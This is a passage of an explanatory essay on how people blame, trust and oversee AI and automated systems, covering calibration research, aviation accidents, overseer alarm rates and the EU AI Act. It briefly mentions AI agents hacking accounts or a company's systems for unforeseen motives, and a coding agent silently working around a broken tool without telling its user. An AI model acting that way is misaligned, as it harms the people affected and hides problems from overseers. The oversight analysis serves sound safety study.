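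Blame also depends on who made a mistake or did something wrong. When only one agent did, people mostly blame that agent, as in Awad's cases of wrong intervention, Meier's experiments, and Carro and Lagnado's case where the AI chose to hack the accounts. The results vary more when both agents are at fault. People blame the human much more than the machine if the human ordered the act, slightly or moderately more if the two shared control of a car, and perhaps no more if they acted independently. This roughly follows how much control the human had over the machine.

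The measure also affects how large the numbers look. Joo's AI got 8% of the responsibility. Carro and Lagnado's got 78 out of 100 for blame, but that isn't a share, because the user was rated separately and got 45. The measure can't explain the whole difference, though, because Joo's AI also got low ratings on separate scales. Her AI systems mislabelled photos or ranked people for vaccines, while Carro and Lagnado's decided to commit a crime. Joo also collected her data in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when fewer people had seen an AI system appear to make a decision.

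Carro and Lagnado cite other studies with mixed results. In some studies of driverless cars, people blamed the system more than the human. In a study set in agriculture, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision. In health care, people blamed humans and AI about equally.

### From stories to real accidents

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, short invented stories. A vignette usually states the key facts, such as that the AI chose to hack the accounts or that the driver could have swerved. After a real accident, such facts are often disputed. After the Santa Monica crash, even the account of where the child had come from changed. The experiments therefore show how people assign blame once they know who did what, but not how well people work out who did what.

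The stories also leave out the conversation that follows real blame, in which a company may deny the charge, a driver may explain what he saw, and someone who blames the wrong party may have to defend that opinion. Awad and colleagues point out that news reports contain more upsetting details than the stories do, and that commentators and community leaders influence what the public thinks. They also note that hypothetical stories are worst at predicting how people would act themselves, and may be better at predicting how they judge others. All five of Carro and Lagnado's experiments used the same bank-hacking story, so their results may not apply to other kinds of harm.

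It isn't clear what participants mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues mention that people can blame a forest fire for driving them from their homes without thinking anyone should punish it. Participants also rated the car and the company similarly, so some of them may have blamed the car as a way of blaming its maker. Asking who should apologise, pay or lose a licence would help separate these meanings.

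The people who assign blame in vignette studies are also outsiders, while in real life the person who used the machine assigns blame too. *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (Jia, Wu and Sundar) starts from research on self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on something else. Joo cites a study that found this bias in people who had made decisions together with an AI.

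Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer compared users with outsiders in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), using a real task instead of a story. One person made decisions with the help of an automated aid while another watched. Douer and Meyer's measure of the user's contribution is how much uncertainty about the user's final decision remains once one knows what the aid indicated:

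contribution = H(decision | aid's output) / H(decision)

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A user's contribution is 1 if they ignore the aid and 0 if they always follow it. If the aid chooses each of two options half the time, a user who follows it in 90% of cases, whichever option it chooses, has a contribution of 0.47. Following it in 99% of cases lowers the contribution to 0.08.

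Users tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations. Observers gave too little weight to how good the system was, so they overestimated the user's contribution. A manager could therefore blame an employee for accepting a rare error from an excellent system, even though the system almost entirely determined the decision and the employee was right to accept it.

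## When trust matches a system's behaviour

An employee is usually right to follow an excellent system's advice, even if it occasionally misleads her, but she would often do better to ignore advice from a poor one. She should trust each system about as much as its performance justifies. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1980s and took some of their first ideas from research on couples.

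### From couples to machines

John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna distinguished three components of trust in *Trust in close relationships* (1985). Predictability concerns what a partner does. For example, a woman expects her husband home by six because he has come home by six for years. Dependability concerns what sort of person he is, so it also covers situations in which she has never seen him. Faith is her confidence that he cares about her and will go on caring whatever happens. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna thought trust rests mainly on predictability early in a relationship, then on dependability, and finally on faith.

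Their evidence came from a survey of established couples, which can't show much about the order. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel himself now calls the study "seriously under-powered". He also describes later research that followed couples for two years and found that whether trust grew or shrank depended less on how a partner had behaved during conflicts than on the motives the other partner saw behind the behaviour.

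In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust machines in three stages, ending with faith. She and Neville Moray tested her ideas on people operating a simulated plant, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). *Revisiting Trust in Machines* reports that their results suggested the opposite order, with faith first.

One explanation, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it work, so at first they had little else to go on. Lee and See therefore treat the three components as kinds of information that people can get in any order: performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Someone who downloads an app described as a tax adviser also learns its purpose first. The app has no motives of its own,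 so her faith has to be in its designers, and that faith has no basis if she uses the app for something they never intended.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. They give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of overtrust. Its crew didn't step in when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills showed undertrust when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

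A user's trust can be right on average and still be of little use to her. Lee and See also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and high specificity, meaning that it concerns a particular function at a particular time. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly argues that users need to recognise when a system is reliable and when it isn't, and that raising or lowering their average trust doesn't help them do that.

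Trust can match a system's capabilities by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that automation researchers call trust appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts every chatbot equally will be right about some of them but won't notice if one gets worse.

Researchers often measure trust by how often people follow a system's advice, but this measures reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on systems to save time or to find out what the systems can do. A busy person, for example, may use a tool she doesn't trust much.

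### When to delegate

Suppose that a success gains the user 10 points, a failure costs her 40, and doing the task herself is worth 2. If the system succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

This is more than 2 only if p is above 0.84, so a system that succeeds five times out of six isn't quite good enough. What she gains or loses depends on what she believes about p and on what it really is:

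| She believes | The truth | She | Expects | Gets | Loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Delegates | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 75% | Delegates | 5 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 90% | Does it herself | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 99% | 88% | Delegates | 9.5 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row she overtrusts the system by 11 points but loses nothing, because both figures are above 84%. The same belief could do harm in a task with more at stake. But if each failure lost her 10 instead of 40, she should delegate to any system that succeeds more than 60% of the time.

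The threshold also depends on how good she is at the task, and people can misjudge that too. If she thought her own work was worth 6, she would demand a success rate of 92%. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another study, drivers relied less on a navigation aid after it made errors, and the drop was larger in a city they knew than in one they didn't. That seems reasonable, since a driver who knows the streets has a better alternative.

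The same payoffs show how much resolution can be worth. System A gets 95 of 100 tasks right and fails unpredictably, while System B gets 80 right and always fails at one recognisable kind of task. Delegating everything to A earns 950 − 200 = 750 points. Someone who knows only B's average should do all 100 tasks herself, for 200 points. If she knows which tasks B fails, she can do those 20 herself and delegate the other 80, for 40 + 800 = 840 points.

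### Judging an answer by its length

Users seldom know p, so they have to estimate it, often from the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' internal confidence. The paper calls the difference between the two the calibration gap. It also describes a discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university, reports that people generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

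Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated accuracy especially when the explanations were longer. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. Length is a reasonable cue with a human adviser, because someone who can write three paragraphs about kidney disease has probably studied it, but a language model can write that much about anything. If a longer explanation raises a user's estimate of the model's accuracy from 80% to 90% while the true accuracy stays at 80%, she will delegate and earn nothing on average instead of 2 points.

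Wording that reflects a model's confidence helps only if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes research in which people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football games. A user who learned to correct for this overconfidence could still make good use of a model's stated confidence.

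### Learning to correct a machine's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can match their trust to an AI's behaviour. Their 200 participants each watched 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and the participant judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could only go by the AI's confidence. They found out immediately whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

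The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but its confidence meant different things:

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| High when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model:

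logit(perceived accuracy) = b + w × logit(reported confidence)

As before, logit is the logarithm of the odds. The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly and in which direction they respond to its confidence. When the AI reports 50%, the logit of its confidence is zero, so the person's estimate depends only on b. At the start, participants thought an AI that reported 50% was right about 65% of the time. By the end, the value of b implied an estimate of about 13% for the overconfident AI and 92% for the underconfident one. In both groups w rose from around 0.5 to nearly 3, so people who learned to distrust the overconfident AI's figures also responded more strongly to differences between those figures.

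People had much more trouble with reversed confidence. In that group, 44% were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the others. According to the model, they changed their minds too slowly. After each answer, w changes by

learning rate × (outcome − perceived accuracy) × logit(reported confidence)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the AI reports 90% and is wrong. A typical participant in this group, with b = 0.6 and w = 0.59 at the start, would have thought it 87% likely to be right. With the learning rate of those who succeeded (0.50), w falls from 0.59 to about −0.4, so one confident mistake is enough to make them read the signal the other way round. With the rate of those who failed (0.015), w falls only to 0.56. By the end, those who failed mostly ignored the AI's confidence. That protected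 them from being misled by it, but it also left them guessing.

The experiment made learning easy in other ways. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the AI's confidence alone, and few real signals are likely to be that informative. Participants also got immediate feedback on every answer. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it often is for users of programming assistants.

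### After a visible error

People can also give up on a system too soon. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

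Stopping after one error is sometimes right. Laplace's rule of succession, which Dawes applied to people's own choices, is a way to estimate a proportion. By this rule, a user who has seen a new system succeed five times out of five should put its success rate at 6/7, or 86%. That is above the delegation threshold of 84%, so she should delegate. One failure lowers the estimate to 6/8, or 75%, and she should stop. If she had seen 48 successes in 50 attempts, the same failure would lower her estimate only from 94% to 92%.

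Later research has qualified the original finding. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. This is compatible with the original finding, because Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Aversion seems to be mainly a reaction to errors people have seen, not a general dislike of algorithms.

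Undertrust can be hard to correct. Lee and See point out that someone who switches off an automatic controller no longer sees how well it works, which may be why trust doesn't fully recover when a machine becomes more reliable. A user who trusts a machine too much might at least notice its failures, although people monitor a machine less when they trust it. Lee and See also report that trust falls after a temporary fault and then gradually recovers. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

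### Blaming one algorithm for another's failure

People may also distrust a system because a different one failed. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung found, mostly using examples from public services, that people who learned that one algorithm had failed expected another to fail too. People generalised less from one person's failure to another person. Longoni and colleagues attribute this difference to people's tendency to see AI systems as more alike than people are.

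Muir and Moray's operators were more selective in their distrust. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports that when they came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. The operators could watch each component for themselves, whereas someone who reads about a failed benefits algorithm may know nothing about the next one except that it is an algorithm.

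Some transfer is justified, because two systems can share a supplier, a model or training data. Say a user thinks a system succeeds 90% of the time, but would succeed only 50% of the time if it had the fault that she has just read about in another. If s is the chance that it has the fault, her estimate should be

(1 − s) × 90% + s × 50% = 90% − 40s%

with s as a number between 0 and 1, so that s = 0.1 gives 86%. She should stop delegating once s is above 0.15. Even a modest suspicion of a shared fault is therefore enough to change her decision, but she needs some reason for the suspicion beyond the fact that both systems are algorithms.

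### A track record or a reason

Some philosophers think that trusting a machine requires only an estimate of how often it succeeds. Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should care more about whether a system's accuracy has been carefully tested than about whether anyone can explain how the system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

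Tests can establish a moderate success rate fairly quickly. If a user starts with no idea of the rate, she can be 95% sure that it is above 84% after 17 successes in a row. But if a failure lost her 7,990 points instead of 40, she would need a success rate above 99.9%, and almost 3,000 successes in a row to be equally sure of it. The new tasks must also resemble the tested ones. A pedestrian can learn little from a long record of ordinary intersections about what a car will do when a truck hides a police officer.

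Danks thinks a good track record isn't enough for people to trust autonomous systems. He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down, but he trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs and values, even though she sometimes surprises him. Autonomous systems will also surprise people, so trust in them would need to be more like trust in a person. But people can't work out a self-driving car's reasons by watching it drive, because it doesn't have humanlike beliefs and desires. Danks says engineers could build cars that reason in a way people can interpret, but this would be a huge change of direction.

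However, an observer may not need anything so humanlike. Just knowing that a car responds only to what its sensors currently detect could help the pedestrian recognise a situation that the record doesn't cover. Such knowledge is process information in Lee and See's sense. But the explanation has to be true, because someone who believes a false one may be worse off than someone who has only the record.

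People seem to consider how a machine works as well as its results. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a grid for hidden targets alongside a software partner. The partner swept the grid row by row, moved at random, or went straight to each target, which looked much like moving at random. An earlier analysis of the task found that people placed more trust in partners that were more capable and in those whose strategy was easier to follow. Trusting a partner that is easier to follow could be sensible, since someone who can see where it is going can search somewhere else.

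### Handlers and working animals

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that trust should rest on familiarity. He focuses mainly on military systems too complex for their users to understand, and thinks people should treat these roughly as handlers treat working dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but she knows how it behaves and can sense when it is likely to misbehave. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about the causes of animal behaviour.

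Under the proposal, handlers would be present while developers train the system. They would see what mistakes it makes and try to trick it, because a handler who had only received the finished product would not know what to watch for. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were suitable for using it. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

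Wood recognises that the analogy between dogs and machines has limits. A fault in networked software can affect many machines at once, whereas a dog's mistake involves only that dog. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, and machines for reasons such as bad data, so a handler must look for different warning signs. Handlers could also become too attached to their machines, as when one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

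It is less clear that familiarity makes people good at prediction. Wood concedes that owners don't always predict their pets' behaviour as well as experts do, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. A handler's gut feeling could also be a poor guide to how well they predict a system. In Schuff and colleagues' study, participants' sense of how predictable a classifier was didn't follow changes in how well they predicted it. Li and Steyvers's participants did learn from experience, but they got feedback within seconds. Handlers would need similarly quick feedback in training, and a record of their predictions to show whether their gut feelings were accurate.

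The proposal is harder to apply when a system is updated often. A handler who works with a dog every day can adjust to its gradual changes, but a company can replace a model overnight, leaving the handler with experience of only the old version. If she started over and needed 17 successes to trust the new version, that would take nearly six days at three tasks a day. With weekly updates, she could then trust it for about one day before it was replaced.

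After an update, a user wouldn't normally have to discard everything she has learned about a system, since most updates presumably leave most behaviour unchanged. But she may not know which parts to test again. Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on very different ones. An update can also make old caution unnecessary. A pedestrian who learned in May that a stopped Waymo might ignore an officer could still wait for the next one to move, even after the company had fixed the fault.

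Wood would involve handlers in the retraining. An army unit could do this with its own system, but a small firm that rents a language model from a large company could not. The firm could keep using the old version while it tried the new one on a fixed set of tasks, including those the old version failed. The resulting track record would partly replace the handler's feel for the system. Building it would also be quicker than getting to know a new dog, because copies of the same software can share a record. Six handlers doing three tasks each could finish the 17 tasks in a day.

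## What human overseers can and cannot foresee

Knowing how a machine usually behaves helps a handler only if she can stop it when it misbehaves. The same is true of anyone who oversees an autonomous system, whether it is a weapon, a fleet of taxis or a program that writes code. An overseer has to do four things:

1. Expect: have some idea of what the system should do next.
2. Notice when it does something else.
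3. Diagnose the problem well enough to know what to do about it.
4. Intervene while there is still time.

An overseer who misunderstands a system may mistake its harmful behaviour for normal behaviour. If she does notice something odd, she may blame the wrong cause, as she easily could with AI agents that break into a company's systems for a motive she hasn't thought of. Her correction may then fail because the system doesn't respond as she expects, and every mistake uses up time.

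### Asiana 214

Airline pilots have overseen automatic systems for decades, and investigators study their accidents in unusual detail. On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good visibility. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the sequence of events:

1. Air traffic control told the crew to stay at 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly, and at that point the plane was much too high.
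2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that takes the plane to a preset altitude. The preset altitude was above the plane, so the plane began to climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.
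4. At 500 feet the speed was right, but the engines were idling and the plane was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing, but they continued.
5. At about 200 feet they realised that they were too low and too slow. They didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, and by then the plane couldn't do it.

The plane hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

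The trouble began with a wrong expectation about the autothrottle. UPI's *NTSB* (2013) reported that the pilot flying said he believed it was "always working", even in HOLD. He was switching from an Airbus, and the trade publisher Informa Markets explains that his actions would have worked on that aircraft. Someone who thinks a machine is controlling the speed has little reason to check it, and the NTSB found that he didn't monitor the airspeed for at least 24 seconds, according to Informa Markets.

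FlightGlobal reports that other 777 and 787 pilots had misunderstood the system much as he had. But two pilots who had taken a class with him said an instructor had specifically warned them about this behaviour, so a classroom warning wasn't enough.

The crew might not have needed to understand the autothrottle better to save the plane. They could have followed the rule at 500 feet without knowing anything about HOLD. The NTSB also lists fatigue, poor supervision and inadequate training among the contributing factors.

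### Automation surprises

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings used the term "automation surprises" in 1997 for situations in which an automatic system does something its crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that the risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Asiana 214 fits this description well. The pilot had given an instruction, but it had a side effect he didn't intend.

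Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the plane's strange behavior, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays. By then they may have too little time to recover.

A display can contain the right information and still be nearly useless. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from observability, which concerns how much mental work it takes to get meaning out of the data. They suggest testing whether a display helps pilots notice things they weren't looking for. A few letters changing on a crowded screen would probably fail this test.

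Some systems also make problems harder to notice by compensating for them. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can silently correct for it until it can correct no further, and then the crew has to take over a plane that is already hard to control. A human co-pilot would have told the crew that he was struggling. A coding agent puts its user in a similar position when it works around a broken tool without telling her.

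Fixing a trap in one automated system doesn't prevent a similar one in another. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, the US aviation regulator's account, describes how its speed fell from the intended 132 knots to 106 with the engines at idle. The pilots were flying by hand but had left on the flight directors, which show a pilot what the automatic system would do. With even one of them on, the automatic thrust control could stay in a mode that left the pilots to control the speed themselves. A320 crews learn to turn both off for this kind of landing. In 2013 the crew of Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, crashed after falling into a similar trap, though the two aircraft worked differently. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the airline to tell its 777 pilots to turn both flight directors off when they weren't following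 their guidance.

After such accidents, reviewers who know the outcome ask how the crew could have missed something so obvious, and designers point out that the system performed as designed. Woods and Sarter see a breakdown in coordination between pilots and automation, and don't think blaming either one helps. They add that most such breakdowns do no harm, because pilots' expertise usually makes up for clumsy design.

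### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already explained why that expertise might not last. Designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators then get less practice but still have to handle the hardest cases.

Bainbridge, a British psychologist, wrote mainly about factories and power stations. She pointed out that physical skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost the skill to run it. Knowledge is also harder to recall when people rarely use it, and people who learn it only in a classroom may not understand much of it. This could explain why the warning about the autothrottle had so little effect.

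An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds can't do this.

Later evidence supports part of her argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were somewhat rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

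Even a skilled operator can't watch attentively for long when very little happens. Bainbridge cites research showing that people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour in these conditions. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

She also thought that a person who must check a computer's decisions may have an impossible task. If the company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the person has no better judgement to check its decisions against. This is too pessimistic for tasks that are easier to check than to do. A passenger who couldn't have planned a route can still see that the taxi has brought her to the wrong street. But the argument applies to much of what people want from advanced systems, such as a diagnosis that no doctor would have reached.

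### Fifty-eight alarms

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. An overseer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. She raises 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of her alarms are true. Investigating all 58 at ten minutes each would take her nearly ten hours.

Now suppose the agent's failures don't look like human failures, and she catches only 40% of them. She raises 4 true alarms out of about 54, and 6 harmful actions get past her. Almost nothing has changed from her point of view, because she still has more than 50 alarms to deal with, nearly all of them false, and she doesn't see the harmful actions she missed.

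She could try to catch more by being more suspicious, but she would then also flag more harmless actions. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, assumes that every action looks suspicious to some degree, that harmful ones look more suspicious on average, and that she flags everything above a threshold. If the degrees of suspicion follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one for harmful ones, she would have to flag about 29% of the harmless actions to catch 80% of the harmful ones again.

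| Overseer | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the failures | 8 | 50 | 14% | 2 |
| Doesn't recognise them as well | 4 | 50 | 7% | 6 |
| The same, but more suspicious | 8 | 288 | 3% | 2 |

Investigating the 296 alarms in the last row would take her 49 hours at ten minutes each. Most people would stop doing it properly long before then.

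The safer a system is, the less likely each alarm is to be true. If only 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, the first overseer would get about 51 alarms, each with a 1 in 63 chance of being true. There would be much less harm overall, but she would hardly ever see a real case, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

After raising an alarm, an overseer must also diagnose the problem correctly and act in time to prevent the harm. If the first overseer diagnoses three quarters of her 8 true alarms correctly and acts in time on half of those, she prevents 3 of the 10 harms. The Asiana crew noticed that they were flying too slowly, but they couldn't use that information to prevent the crash.

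### Do people correct faulty output?

Experiments with AI advice suggest that people often let mistakes through. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%, though a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

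In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. An overseer who intervenes in a system better than she is may therefore make its decisions worse. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy, and an overseer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if she prevents a few disasters.

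Policymakers rely heavily on human review despite such results. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in US proposals for government AI. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that the policies assume abilities people don't have. He thinks this makes the policies harmful, because a nominal overseer makes it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. He told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025).

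*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, describes a real-life counterexample, a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to miscalculate some scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against what the caller had said and the family's records, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had only the image. Green's criticism therefore doesn't apply to every overseer, but it does put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to rely on one.

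### Making oversight work

Some remedies have experimental support. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though not always thoroughly enough. Telling people that an aid can fail seems less effective than letting them experience a failure.

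Better information can help too. In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007), Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee gave some drivers in a simulator a display that continuously showed how the cruise control was handling the car ahead. When the situation exceeded the system's braking limits, these drivers braked faster and more consistently and had no collisions. The display helped them anticipate the system's limits as well as detect them, because they could see a limit approaching and switch the system off beforehand.

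Bainbridge suggested that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that they should make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For emergencies that develop too fast for anyone to follow, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

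The evidence on authority is less direct. The hotline staff could override the tool, but nobody compared them with staff who couldn't. Woods and Sarter warn that the power to take over completely isn't enough, because a user who must choose between leaving everything to the machine and doing everything herself will tend to take over late, when the situation is already getting worse. They want users to be able to redirect a system while it keeps working.

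Training is also limited because an instructor can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly treats the variability of human behaviour as an asset, and argues that few of the usual remedies would work without it. Woods and Sarter report that companies under economic pressure tend to use improvements in training to shorten it rather than to produce better pilots. Yet Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

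An organisation can also measure how well its overseers catch failures. Software at airports inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon wasn't real. This gives screeners practice and shows how many weapons they miss. An AI company could similarly plant fake harmful actions among an agent's real actions. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, but telling them afterwards which failures were planted should reduce this distrust. Planted cases can't show how well overseers would catch a kind of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

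### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its main requirements closely match the four steps. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

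These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

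Article 14 is mainly a requirement on design. If nobody can anticipate a system's failures well enough to oversee it, the system doesn't meet the requirement and the provider shouldn't sell it for a high-risk use. On this reading, the law makes a degree of predictability a condition of sale. Green's criticism applies if one instead reads the article as assuming that effective oversight is always possible.

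The article doesn't say what catch rate counts as "effective". The overseer who catches 40% of harmful actions may understand the system's documented limits, know about automation bias and have a stop button. A regulator who looked only at these arrangements could approve them without learning that the overseer misses the other 60%. Tests with planted failures would reveal this. A stop button also helps only when stopping is safe, as it is for software that ranks job applicants but not for a plane in the air.

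### Weapons with unpredictable effects

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to outlaw autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people, and to restrict where, when and against which targets armed forces may use the rest.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. A commander has to make these judgements before an attack, which she can't do without knowing its likely effects.

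She doesn't necessarily have to predict each strike, though. Suppose a weapon mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian lorries for a military one. If she uses it for ten minutes over an airfield where two civilian lorries will pass, the chance that it attacks one of them is 0.2%. If she uses it for a day over a city where 5,000 will pass, the chance of at least one such attack is over 99%, assuming the mistakes are independent. Limits on time and place can therefore make a weapon's effects more acceptable without changing how it works.

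In the example, the weapon would pass a predictability test over the city, because she could predict almost with certainty that it would attack civilians. That would be a reason not to use it, so a ban on unpredictable weapons can add to the rules that protect civilians but can't replace them. "Sufficiently" also needs a standard, and the 1 in 1,000 figure has to come from tests. An enemy will look for conditions that the tests didn't cover, such as military lorries disguised as civilian ones.

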